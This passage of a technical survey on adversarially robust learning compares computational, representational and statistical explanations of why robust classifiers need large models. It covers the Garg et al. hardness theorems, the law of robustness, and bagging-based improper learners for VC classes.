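Theorem 20, the positive part of the result, shows that a learner with unlimited computation can robustly learn the task with a model of 2λ bits, made up of one seed for P and one for Q, using on the order of λ/ε examples. An efficient learner can do so with a model of α + β bits, using on the order of (α + β)/ε examples.

By Theorem 21, no efficient learner with models of at most α/2 bits can achieve error below 1/3, even without an adversary. By Theorem 22, for some constant c, no efficient learner with models of c·β/log λ bits can achieve robust error below 1/3 against an adversary who may change (1 − R)n/2 symbols.

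The efficient learner in Theorem 20 relies on the training examples being unaltered. It reads m directly, computes Enc(m) and subtracts it from the fourth part of the input, which reveals the selected part of Q. Each label also gives a linear equation in the selected bits of P. The learner returns any pair of strings that fits all the examples. Since the decoder corrects every permitted alteration, such a pair makes no robust errors on the training set, and the finite-class bound limits its robust error on new inputs. The target class contains 2^(2λ) classifiers, one for each pair of seeds, while the output class contains 2^(α+β), one for each pair of strings.

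The following sizes illustrate the theorems, with λ = 128, α = 10,000 and β = 1,000,000:

| Learner | Adversary | Model size | Result | Bits in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Yes | 2λ | Succeeds | 256 |
| Efficient | Yes | α + β | Succeeds | 1,010,000 |
| Efficient | No | At most α/2 | Fails | 5,000 |
| Efficient | Yes | At most c·β/log λ | Fails | About 143,000 × c |

The theorems are asymptotic, so they guarantee nothing at any particular size, including λ = 128. If each symbol has log₂ λ bits, the proof requires the constant c to be at most about 0.044, which puts the last entry at roughly 6,300 bits. When there is no adversary, an efficient learner can solve the task by storing only P, which takes 10,000 bits. At these sizes, the bounds therefore separate efficient learners from unlimited ones but do not show that robustness requires a larger model. They do show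 this once β/log λ is far larger than α, as it is for large λ when α = λ^5 and β = λ^10. The paper's informal summary gives the robust requirement as proportional to β, slightly more than the β/log λ that the proof establishes.

### Easy to run, hard to find

The 256-bit model in the illustration is a practical classifier that runs in polynomial time. To label an input, it expands its two seeds into P and Q, then decodes the message and computes the inner product exactly as the large model does. The large model is no more accurate or robust, and its only advantage is that an efficient learner can find it.

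A limit on the time to run a model is therefore different from a limit on the time to find it. Finzi and colleagues limit the running time. Among all programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimizes the combined length of the program and the data encoded with its help. The length of that program is their measure of the structure in the dataset. They prove that the output of a generator with a fresh random seed has almost no structure in this sense and looks almost completely random. In the task of Garg and colleagues, all the examples depend on one fixed pair of seeds. The program could include the seeds, so the measure would be at most about 2λ bits, however hard the seeds are to find. Finzi and colleagues also mention a variant restricted to models that a given training procedure can reach, which would account for the difficulty of the search.

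Theorem 21 also rules out training a large model and then efficiently compressing it. Suppose an efficient compressor, with or without the training data, could reduce the large model to at most α/2 bits with error below 1/3. Running the learner and then the compressor would efficiently produce a small model, which contradicts the theorem. Similarly, Theorem 22 rules out efficient compression to c·β/log λ bits if the compressed model must be robust.

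The argument applies to any efficient method, including the usual ways of shrinking neural networks, such as deleting weights or training a small network to imitate a large one. The theorems do not rule out moderate savings, such as compressing the 1,010,000 bits in the illustration to 7,000.

The compressor fails for typical seeds as well as rare ones, because the proof chooses the seeds at random. Blanc and colleagues point out that cryptographic assumptions give stronger lower bounds than PAC learning requires, since a learner already falls short of the PAC requirement if it fails on a single target. They therefore worked from NP-hardness. The added strength is useful for a claim about compression, because hardness for a few unusual models would be little obstacle in practice.

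Even recognizing that a small equivalent exists is hard. Goldberg and colleagues discuss the problem of deciding whether a string has a short program that prints it within a given time. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm solves this problem in general. In the present task, an output of g always has a short program, consisting of g and the seed, whereas a truly random P almost never has one. An efficient test for short programs would therefore distinguish outputs of g from random strings.

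The construction also needs this assumption. If an efficient algorithm could invert g, a learner for the simple task without an adversary could recover P by Gaussian elimination, invert g to obtain a seed, and return λ bits.

### How far the result reaches

Garg and colleagues claim only that computational limits can force models to be large in some tasks. They leave open whether this happens in real-world problems, and note that most results of this type have the same limitation. Computational limits can explain the lower robust accuracy of small neural networks only if a small robust network exists and is hard to find, and the theorems establish neither condition.

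The task also differs from image classification in that the proof requires noise-free labels. If a random fraction of the labels were wrong, Gaussian elimination would fail, and recovering P would become the problem of learning parity with noise, which Garg and colleagues cite as believed to be intractable. The larger output class would then no longer make efficient learning possible. The adversary is also strong. Although the codes that protect u1 and u2 take up space, with R = 1/4 the adversary can still rewrite up to about one symbol in seven, anywhere in the input.

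The large models are also not overparameterized in the usual deep learning sense of having more parameters than training examples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound gives a sample size of about 7 million for the 1,010,000-bit model, compared with about 1,800 for the 256-bit model. The bound does not settle whether an efficient learner could manage with fewer examples.

Garg and colleagues present the robust part as a computational extension of Bubeck and Sellke's law, which holds that robustness itself can require many parameters. That law cannot be the reason for the large models here, since 2λ bits are enough for a robust classifier.

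## The representational view: robustness needs many parameters however long the learner searches

The representational view is that small models are too simple to be robust. The best-known evidence for it is the law of robustness, which Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 and offered as a partial explanation of why deep networks have so many more parameters than they seem to need.

### The law of robustness

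The law concerns functions that output real numbers. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L·r. A small L limits an adversary. If a classifier's label is the sign of f and f(x) = 1, the adversary has to move x by at least 1/L to change the label.

The law also assumes noisy labels. Let the labels lie between −1 and 1, and let σ² be the average variance of the label once the input is known. No function can predict fresh labels with a mean squared error below this noise level, but a flexible function can get below it on the training examples by matching their noise. Suppose a function from a class with p real parameters does so by a margin ε. As Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, states the law, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

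ε·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of coordinates in an input. Fitting n labels usually takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes on the order of nd, which is d times as many.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The product nd is 47,040,000, the number of pixel values in the whole training set. Ignoring ε, constants and logarithms, the bound falls with p as follows:

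| Parameters p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 |
| 6,000,000 | 2.8 |
| 47,040,000 | 1 |

These figures show only how the bound scales. Peter's version with explicit constants, which he did not try to optimize, includes a factor of 1/512. On data of MNIST's size, that version guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for models with fewer than about 50 parameters, even when they fit purely random labels exactly.

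The number of pixels may also be the wrong value for d. Images of digits fill only a small part of the space of all pixel patterns. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that if data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the relevant dimension can be that of the surface. If the effective dimension were 20, for example, the threshold for MNIST would be 1.2 million parameters instead of 47 million.

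### Why a smooth function rarely matches noise

The proof relies on a property of the input distribution called isoperimetry. A distribution is c-isoperimetric if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

Pr[|f(x) − E f| ≥ t] ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where E f is the mean of f. In high dimensions, a smooth function of such an input is therefore almost constant. With d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, the output differs from its mean by 0.2 or more with probability at most 3 in 10 million. With L = 10 the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. Uniform distributions on a sphere and suitably scaled Gaussian distributions are isoperimetric with a constant c that does not grow with d.

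The main steps are easiest to follow when the labels are random signs (+1 or −1) and the class contains N functions, each with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most L.

1. Suppose f has mean squared error at most 1 − ε on the training examples. Expanding the square shows that the average of yᵢ·f(xᵢ) is at least ε/2, so f must correlate with the random labels.
2. Subtracting the mean of f from its values changes this average by at most the size of the average label, which is negligible for large n. The correlation must therefore come from the fluctuations of f around its mean.
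3. By isoperimetry, these fluctuations have a typical size of at most about L·√(c/d). Multiplied by random signs, they tend to cancel. For one fixed f, the probability that they correlate strongly enough is at most about exp(−C·nε²d/(cL²)) for some constant C.
4. The probability that any of the N functions succeeds is at most N times as large. Success is therefore unlikely unless ln N is at least of order nε²d/(cL²), which rearranges to L of order at least ε·√(nd/(c·ln N)).

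A class with p real parameters is infinite, but a fine grid of parameter values approximates it closely enough, and ln N for the grid is p times a logarithmic factor. The last step of the proof is the same step that proves the finite-class bound, and ln N is again proportional to the model size in bits. The proof does not depend on running time, so the law applies equally to efficient learners and learners with unlimited time.

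A simple construction shows that about nd parameters can be enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.4 apart, so we can centre a cone of radius 1/2 on each training point without any overlap:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ·max(0, 1 − 2‖x − xᵢ‖).

This function fits every label exactly and has Lipschitz constant 2. It stores the n training points and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, so the threshold nd is roughly how many numbers are needed to memorize the training set. But the function is useless as a predictor because it outputs 0 on almost every new input.

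### Which assumptions the law needs

Bubeck and Sellke's proof requires weights of at most polynomial size, because otherwise no finite grid covers the parameters. They also constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. For two-layer networks, Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj had conjectured that the law holds for arbitrary weights. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for networks of piecewise-linear units, which include the ReLU, max(0, t).

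Shmalo's proof analyzes the function a network computes instead of its weights. Each ReLU unit creates a crease along a flat surface in the input space, and creases on different surfaces cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change slope by at most 2L at a crease, so a smooth network has bounded creases however large its weights are. This gives a lower bound on L of order √(n/w) for a network of width w, so a smooth fit needs about one neuron per training example. Shmalo also constructs a smooth two-layer fit with 2n neurons for well-separated data in high dimension, so the bound is nearly optimal in that setting.

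Peter relaxes other assumptions. The rate stays the same when the inputs come from a Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before, if there are enough examples. It also holds for heavier-tailed distributions if the number of parameters is not too large compared with n. For data from several clusters with different isoperimetry constants, the average constant can replace the worst one.

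The factor d depends on this kind of concentration. For arbitrary data distributions, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound of order √(n/p), which requires only about n parameters for a smooth fit. They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that applies to functions of any size. For MNIST, where d = 784, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so that bound does not rule out a smooth fit.

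Having nd parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a 2023 study by Bombari and colleagues in which random features models stayed non-robust at every size, while neural tangent kernel models became robust once their parameter count p reached the order of nd.

### From smooth functions to classifiers

A classifier jumps from one label to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The score behind it may have one, but dividing the score by 1,000 also divides that constant by 1,000 without changing any label. von Berg and colleagues therefore use class stability, S(f), the expected distance from a fresh input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently.

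Their Corollary 6 applies to a finite class F with ln|F| ≥ n and isoperimetric inputs, under mild conditions on the shape of the input space and the decision regions. Let R* be the lowest error on fresh data that any member of F achieves, and suppose R* is at least ε. If n is large enough for the given ε and δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in F with training error at most R* − ε satisfies

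S(f) < max{ (3K/ε)·√(c·ln|F|/(nd)), √((8c/d)·ln(6K/ε)) },

where K is an absolute constant. The second term shrinks as d grows. A stability that does not shrink with d therefore requires ln|F|, which stands in for the number of parameters, to be of order nd. Without the conditions on shape, the proof gives a weaker bound of order ln|F|/(n√d). The threshold is then n√d, or about 1.7 million for MNIST.

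Isoperimetry also caps the stability of any classifier, of any size, that splits the inputs evenly. The signed distance to the decision boundary has Lipschitz constant 1, so it stays close to its mean, and the mean must be near zero if half the inputs lie on each side. With c = 1 and d = 784, S(f) can be at most about 0.15, while two typical inputs are 1.4 apart. A classifier can be both balanced and highly stable only if the data form separate clusters. Von Berg and colleagues note that their results extend to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, which cover this case.

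They also measured stability in trained networks. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated each input's distance to the boundary by running several attacks at radii up to 2.0, and repeated every run with five random seeds. Stability rose with width on CIFAR-10 and then levelled off. Convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 showed the same trend, as did MNIST networks with discontinuous units.

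The eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception, because their stability at first fell as width increased. The narrowest had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99%, and the widest only two. The extra passes gave the narrow networks an advantage, because further training keeps pushing the boundary away from the examples. When von Berg and colleagues trained every network for seven passes, stability rose across the whole range of widths. It also rose at large widths when they extended the range to 16,384. In a separate test on synthetic Gaussian data, the trend no longer held once they made the data much less concentrated, and the widest networks became less stable.

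These experiments are consistent with the law but do not show where its threshold lies. On CIFAR-10, stability had already levelled off in an eight-layer network of width 2,048, which has about 36 million weights, less than a quarter of nd (154 million). Von Berg and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited stability of the best classifier that such networks can represent. The networks were poor classifiers at any width, with test accuracy of only around 50% on CIFAR-10. Attacks can also overstate the distance to the boundary, since they may miss the nearest input with a different label. Most importantly, the experiments measure only what ordinary training finds at each width. A more stable narrow network might exist that training cannot find, as the computational view predicts.

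### From a smooth fit to robust error

The law bounds the Lipschitz constant of a function that fits the training data, but robust learning aims for low robust error on fresh data. More, Das and colleagues (2026) studied the connection for squared error in *Does Order Matter*. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L has training error at most σ² − ε, and the adversary can move an input by up to ρ. The robust training error is then at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)², but the robust error on fresh data is at least σ². With σ² = 1, ε = 0.75, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.36, while the robust error on fresh data is at least 1. A function that fits noise smoothly will therefore look much more robust on the training data than it is.

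More and colleagues then use this gap to derive lower bounds on L. Over the whole class of Lipschitz functions, they recover the order n^(1/d) from Wu and colleagues. For functions with small robust loss, the bound depends on ρ, and for a fixed ρ it levels off as n grows, at 5 in the example above. Neither bound includes the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that the number of parameters enters only with an additional assumption such as isoperimetry, so their results add no new reason for a robust model to be large.

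### Tasks whose robust classifiers must be complex

Other results, which don't involve noisy labels, compare the simplest accurate classifier with the simplest robust one. In the first example in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), the label y is +1 or −1, and each input coordinate independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. With 100,000 coordinates, the sign of their sum is an excellent classifier, because the sum is typically about 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316. But an adversary who can change every coordinate by 1/2 can shift the sum by 50,000, enough to flip its sign, and Nakkiran proves that every other linear classifier is also fragile. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding removes the adversary's changes and restores the original accuracy.

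The robust classifier here is not linear, but it is no larger than a linear one because it has no adjustable parameters. The remedy in such a case is a different form of model, not more parameters of the same form.

Nakkiran's second example requires far more complexity. The input is a random string z and one extra number that reveals the label g(z), where g is a function that no algorithm can predict noticeably better than chance in less than exponential time. A standard classifier reads the extra number, but the adversary can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute g. The adversary in the task of Garg and colleagues also removes the easy way to find the label, but in that task two short seeds are enough to compute it.

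*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that robust classification can require networks of size exponential in d even on data that look more benign. The two classes are well separated, so a perfectly robust classifier exists, and a flat surface can divide them, so ordinary classification is easy. The lower bound holds for some tasks of this kind however small the adversary's radius is.

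A small construction shows how robust classification can need far more parameters than ordinary classification. Each of the 2^(d−1) corners of a (d−1)-dimensional cube gets an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. An additional coordinate equals 1/2 plus a tiny amount for label 1 and 1/2 minus the same amount for label 0. A linear classifier needs only this last coordinate. An adversary can set it to exactly 1/2, so a robust classifier must determine every corner's label from the other d−1 coordinates. A class that can do this for every labelling has a VC dimension of at least 2^(d−1). The VC dimension of ReLU networks is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, so the networks need a number of parameters exponential in d.

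For data on a k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the required network size that are both exponential in k instead of d. Fitting the training set robustly takes far fewer parameters. If the two classes are well separated, about nd parameters are enough for zero robust error on n training examples, and some multiple of √(nd) is necessary. They conjecture that this gap in required size explains why adversarially trained networks often have almost no robust error on training data but high robust error on test data.

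The exponential bounds are worst-case results. In the cube example, no learner can predict the labels of corners it has not seen, so a learner would need exponentially many training examples as well as an exponentially large model. Such tasks cannot explain why large networks become robust on a realistic amount of data when small ones do not. Natural tasks presumably have more regular labels, and a much smaller robust network may exist for them.

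### Can a learner avoid the cost by ignoring the noise?

The law allows some small models to be robust. Suppose the data form two well-separated clusters, a simple linear rule separates them by a wide margin, and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. The linear rule has a robust error of 10%, and no classifier of any size can do better. The law does not restrict the linear rule because its training error is at the noise level, not below it. Only a learner that also fits the wrong labels needs nd parameters, and fitting those labels does not make it more accurate on fresh data.

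Modern networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the law is relevant to practice. But *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) reports numerical results suggesting that robustness may require stopping training considerably before ordinary error reaches its minimum. If so, part of the apparent need for size comes from fitting the training data so closely, which a learner could avoid.

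The lower bound also depends on the amount of noise, because it is proportional to ε, which cannot exceed σ². If 1% of binary labels are wrong at random, σ² is about 0.04. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 only when p is below ε²nd. For MNIST that is about 75,000 parameters, compared with 47 million for purely random labels. When data has few label errors, the law therefore gives little reason to think a robust network needs many millions of weights.

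The law does not apply to the tasks of Garg and colleagues, where σ² is zero. On a noisy task, both explanations could be true. The law would set a minimum size for any smooth model that fits the noise, and an efficient learner might need an even larger model because it cannot find the smallest one.

Nakkiran likewise warns that hypotheses about how complex classifiers are can overlap with hypotheses about how hard they are to learn. For example, gradient descent might be too weak to find robust networks and tend to produce networks too simple to be robust. A failure to train a small robust network would then be evidence for both views. An explicit small network that is robust on the same task would refute the representational view for that task, but not the computational view.

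## The statistical view: learners confined to the class can fail at any sample size

A proper learner can fail even with unlimited computing time, because the training examples may not reveal which member of the target class is robust. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails this way at every sample size. They also proved that an improper learner can succeed on any class of finite VC dimension.

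### A class that defeats every proper learner

A small version of the construction has six points on a line, at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. All six have label 1, and the adversary can move each of them by up to 1. The target class has one classifier for each of the 15 pairs of points. Each classifier gives label 0 to one input near each point of its pair and label 1 to everything else, and no two classifiers give label 0 to the same input.

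| Classifier | Pair | Inputs with label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 20 | 10.01 and 20.01 |
| 2 | 10 and 30 | 10.02 and 30.02 |
| … | … | … |
| 10 | 30 and 40 | 30.10 and 40.10 |
| 11 | 30 and 50 | 30.11 and 50.11 |
| … | … | … |
| 15 | 50 and 60 | 50.15 and 60.15 |

Classifier 1 labels the points 10 and 20 correctly, but the adversary can move 10 to 10.01 and change its prediction. Each classifier is therefore fragile at the two points of its pair and robust at the other four.

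The VC dimension is 1, because the class cannot label any two inputs in all four ways. If some classifier labels both inputs 0, every other classifier labels both 1, so no classifier gives them different labels. Otherwise, the labelling that gives both inputs 0 is missing.

Now let the distribution be uniform over four of the six points. The classifier for the two absent points has zero robust error, but the learner is not told which points are absent. Suppose it receives two examples, the points 10 and 20. Classifiers 10 to 15 make no robust errors on them, so the data do not distinguish among these six. Two of the four unseen points belong to the distribution. If every pair is equally likely, the learner's choice has robust error 0 with probability 1/6, 1/4 with probability 2/3, and 1/2 with probability 1/6, for an average of 1/4. If both examples are the same point, the lowest possible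 average error rises to 0.3.

The general version has 3m points. Each classifier is fragile at m of them, and each distribution is uniform over 2m of them. A proper learner with m examples again has an average robust error of at least 1/4, for any m. Montasser and colleagues conclude that for every proper learner there is a distribution on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

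With enough examples, a learner would see all 2m points and identify the right classifier. To construct a single class on which proper learners fail at every sample size, Montasser and colleagues give each m its own group of 3m points and combine the classifiers for all the groups. A classifier built for one group labels the points of every other group 0, so it doesn't help there. The VC dimension of the combined class is still 1. For any sample size m, a proper learner with m examples fails on the distributions on group m.

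PAC learning requires a single sample size that is enough for every distribution. The theorem rules this out for proper learners on this class, although RERM does succeed on any one of these distributions given enough samples.

An improper learner can solve the task by returning the classifier that labels every input 1. No member of the class gives label 0 to an entire interval, so every robustly realizable example has label 1. A learner that always returns this classifier has model size zero by the measure of Garg and colleagues. The learner has to leave the target class here but does not need a larger model.

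### Why ordinary learning is different

Without an adversary, a proper learner loses very little. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, compare the sample complexities in the realizable setting. The best learner needs on the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, where d is the VC dimension. Any learner that picks a member of the class with no training errors needs at most about log(1/ε) times as many. Some classes force every proper learner to pay this logarithmic factor. On others, such as halfspaces, which divide the input space with a flat surface, a proper learner reaches the optimal order.

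The difference comes from the sets of examples on which classifiers can err. In ordinary learning, these sets are exactly as varied as the labellings the class can produce, so the VC dimension limits both. Sets of robust errors can be far more varied. In the construction above, the class has VC dimension 1, yet any choice of m points is the set of robust errors of some classifier. A classifier can therefore look robust on the training examples by chance, and the VC dimension does not limit how often this happens.

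The failure at every sample size also requires perturbation sets with no common size limit. If the adversary has at most k altered versions of each input, RERM alone succeeds with on the order of d·log k/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. Montasser (2026) credits this bound to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. Montasser and colleagues showed that a proper learner sometimes cannot avoid the factor log k.

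Digital images have such a limit k, because each pixel can take only finitely many values. If the adversary can change each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by up to 8 grey levels, k is at most 17^784, and its base-2 logarithm is about 3,200. On such data, the impossibility theorem no longer rules out learning, but the number of examples needed may grow by a factor of up to a few thousand. Nobody has shown that natural image tasks come near this worst case.

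### The first improper learner

The 2019 paper also gave an improper learner for every class of finite VC dimension. The number of training examples it needs depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible pattern of answers occurs at some input. With thresholds at 3 and 5, for example, no input receives the answers (0, 1). Any two thresholds similarly miss a pattern, so thresholds have d* = 1. Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. Some classes reach this limit, but d* is much smaller for many natural classes. According to Montasser, it equals d for halfspaces and is polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold units.

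The learner of Montasser and colleagues works as follows.

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training set whose size is a certain multiple of d. This produces a pool of candidate classifiers.
2. Add all altered versions of the training examples to the data. Group together inputs on which all the candidates give the same answers, and keep one from each group.
3. Apply boosting, which builds a vote one classifier at a time and gives more weight to inputs that the earlier choices got wrong.

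The result is a majority vote that makes no robust errors on the training set. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner's sample complexity is on the order of d·d*/ε, which can be exponential in d. The learner makes about m^d calls to RERM and needs about m^(d·d*) further steps. With d = 10 and m = 1,000 examples, that is about 10^30 calls. Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that the method might not be practical and suggested research into simpler votes, such as bagging.

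### Why a vote succeeds where each voter fails

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes their majority vote. In the six-point example, classifiers 10, 11 and 14 are fragile at the pairs 30 and 40, 30 and 50, and 40 and 60, respectively. At the point 30, the adversary can fool classifier 10 with the input 30.10 or classifier 11 with the input 30.11, but no single input fools both. The majority vote of any three different classifiers in this class labels every input 1, so it is robust at all six points, although each classifier alone is fragile at two.

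Montasser proved a similar result for every class of finite VC dimension. Let f_S be the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample S of n examples.

Suppose first that the adversary must fix a rule φ, which maps each input x to one altered version φ(x), before the learner receives any data. Robust learning is then ordinary learning on the inputs φ(x). RERM makes no training errors on these inputs, and the VC dimension is still at most d, so ordinary learning theory bounds the average error at φ(x) by about d/n.

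This bound does not apply to a single classifier, because the adversary sees the classifier before choosing the alteration. Against a vote of classifiers trained on many random samples, the adversary's best alteration of x is the one that fools the largest fraction of them. This choice depends on the distribution and on RERM, but not on any particular sample, so the adversary could have made it before the samples were drawn. The bound for fixed rules therefore applies, and for most inputs x, no alteration fools more than a small fraction of the classifiers.

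In symbols, the quantity

E over (x, y) of max over z in U(x) of Pr over S [f_S(z) ≠ y]

falls roughly as d/n. For a single classifier, the maximum comes inside the probability over S, and the result can stay above a positive constant for every n.

A real learner has only one training set, so Montasser replaces fresh samples with resamples:

1. Pick a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and run RERM on them.
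3. Repeat this N times, with N on the order of d* + log(1/δ), and return the majority vote.

In the realizable setting, for any perturbation sets, the robust error of the vote is at most on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The dual VC dimension now affects only the number of voters, not the number of examples.

### At most 60d errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same rate a month later, with a simpler resampling scheme and a proof that uses little more than counting. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2. The exact version runs RERM on all 2^m subsets of the training set and takes the majority vote. Both papers disclose that AI models helped to develop the proofs.

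A leave-one-out test measures how well the vote does on fresh data. For each of the m examples, the test removes that example, forms the vote from all subsets of the rest, and checks the vote on the removed example. In the realizable setting, the vote makes a robust error on at most 60d of the m examples, however large m is.

Let q be the number of examples on which this test fails. For each of them, fix an altered input z_i in U(x_i) that the vote labels wrongly. Let h_A be the classifier that RERM returns on the subset A. We can assume that d is at least 1 and q is greater than d.

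1. Take one of the q examples. Half of the 2^m subsets omit it, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets mislabel z_i, since their majority does. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at z_i. Averaged over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the inputs z_i.
2. Let g be the fraction of subsets for which h_A is wrong on at least q/5 of these inputs. The average number of errors is at most g·q + (1 − g)·q/5. This is at least q/4 only if g is at least 1/16.
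3. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q inputs, by a standard result called Sauer's lemma. At least 2^m/16 subsets produce a pattern with q/5 or more errors, so at least 2^m/(16·(eq/d)^d) of them produce the same one.
4. If h_A is wrong at z_i, the subset A must omit example i, because RERM gets every altered version of its own training examples right. All the subsets that produce the shared pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. There are at most 2^(m − q/5) such subsets.
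5. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, which is smaller, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, because the left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. Therefore q is less than 60d.

Only step 4 involves robustness. A classifier trained on an example is guaranteed to be correct throughout that example's perturbation set, so errors can come only from classifiers trained without it. Many examples could fail the test only if a large share of the subsets omitted the same large group of examples, and too few subsets do.

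A fresh example is statistically no different from a removed one, so the average robust error of a vote trained on m examples is at most 60d/(m + 1). On the class where proper learners fail, with m = 1,000, any proper learner has an average robust error of at least 25% on some distribution, while the vote has at most 6% on every distribution for which the problem is realizable. With a million examples, the lower bound for proper learners is still 25%, and the upper bound for the vote falls to 0.006%.

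Hanneke and Shaeiri turn the average into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ by building such votes from many initial segments of the training data and taking a majority vote over the results.

### When no member of the class is perfect

In the agnostic setting, a simple majority is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the fraction of voters for label 1 as a score. They compute the scores from roughly the first two thirds of the data and use the last third to choose the cut-off above which the classifier answers 1. If R* is the lowest robust error in the target class, the result has robust error at most

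R* + C·(√(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m)

for some constant C. When R* is zero, this reduces to the realizable rate. In general, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of R*. Montasser's bound for the agnostic setting has the same form as this general rate, apart from extra logarithmic factors.

Both of Hanneke and Shaeiri's rates are optimal up to constant factors, because ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x, and it already requires this many examples. They are optimal for guarantees that cover every perturbation map, but far fewer examples may be enough for a particular map. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme case of an adversary who can replace any input with any other. Only the two constant classifiers are then worth considering, and in the realizable setting a single example is enough to choose between them,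 even if the target class has infinite VC dimension.

### How many calls to RERM

No learner can run RERM on all 2^m subsets, but a random selection of them is enough. The selected voters must closely match the full vote at every input at once, because the adversary chooses the input. This is a learning problem with the roles of classifiers and data reversed, so the number of voters needed depends on the dual VC dimension, d*. For a fixed level of confidence, on the order of d* voters are enough, and the learner can train them all in parallel, whereas boosting has to train them one after another.

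Montasser also proved that d* calls can be necessary. For every d, there are classes of VC dimension d, with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some realizable distribution. This holds even if the learner is improper and has an arbitrarily large training set. For d = 10, d* is 2,047.

The case d = 1, where d* is 3, shows the mechanism. In this construction each altered input fools at most one classifier. Suppose a learner has made two calls and received the classifiers f1 and f2. Let u be an altered input with correct label 1 that fools f1, and v one with correct label 0 that fools f2:

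| Altered input | Correct label | f1 | f2 | Any other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

f1 assigns u and v the same label, and so does f2, although the correct labels differ. The construction shuffles the names of the inputs at random, so a learner that knows only f1 and f2 cannot tell u from v and has to guess. Adding a third classifier removes the need to guess, because the majority vote of the three is correct on both inputs.

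For larger d, an altered input can fool up to 2^d − 1 classifiers. This is half of d* − 1, so a vote among d* − 1 classifiers can tie, but no altered input can fool a majority of d* different ones. More training data does not help because the construction includes so many classifiers, relative to the number of examples, that the learner still cannot identify the robust one.

In ordinary learning, by contrast, Montasser notes that a vote of three classifiers trained on independent samples achieves the optimal rate. His lower bound, however, applies only to learners that access the class solely through RERM's outputs. A learner with an explicit description of the class might do better than this bound.

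The upper bound implies that bagging gives an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting if d* is not too large and RERM runs in polynomial time, as it does for halfspaces under common perturbation sets. In the agnostic setting, the learner must also be able to check efficiently whether a given classifier makes a robust error on an example.

Bagging runs RERM many times, so it does not help when RERM is intractable. On the tasks of Garg and colleagues, no efficient learner can run RERM over the target class even once.

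### The size of the vote

A vote of N classifiers from a class with model size p has a model size of up to N·p bits. If each member takes 1,000 bits, a vote of 2,047 members takes up to about 2 million bits. Since d* can be exponential in d, the vote can be larger than a single member by a factor exponential in d. In these cases the class contains a robust classifier, but the learner returns a far larger one. This is overparameterization in the same sense as in the computational view, but for a different reason.

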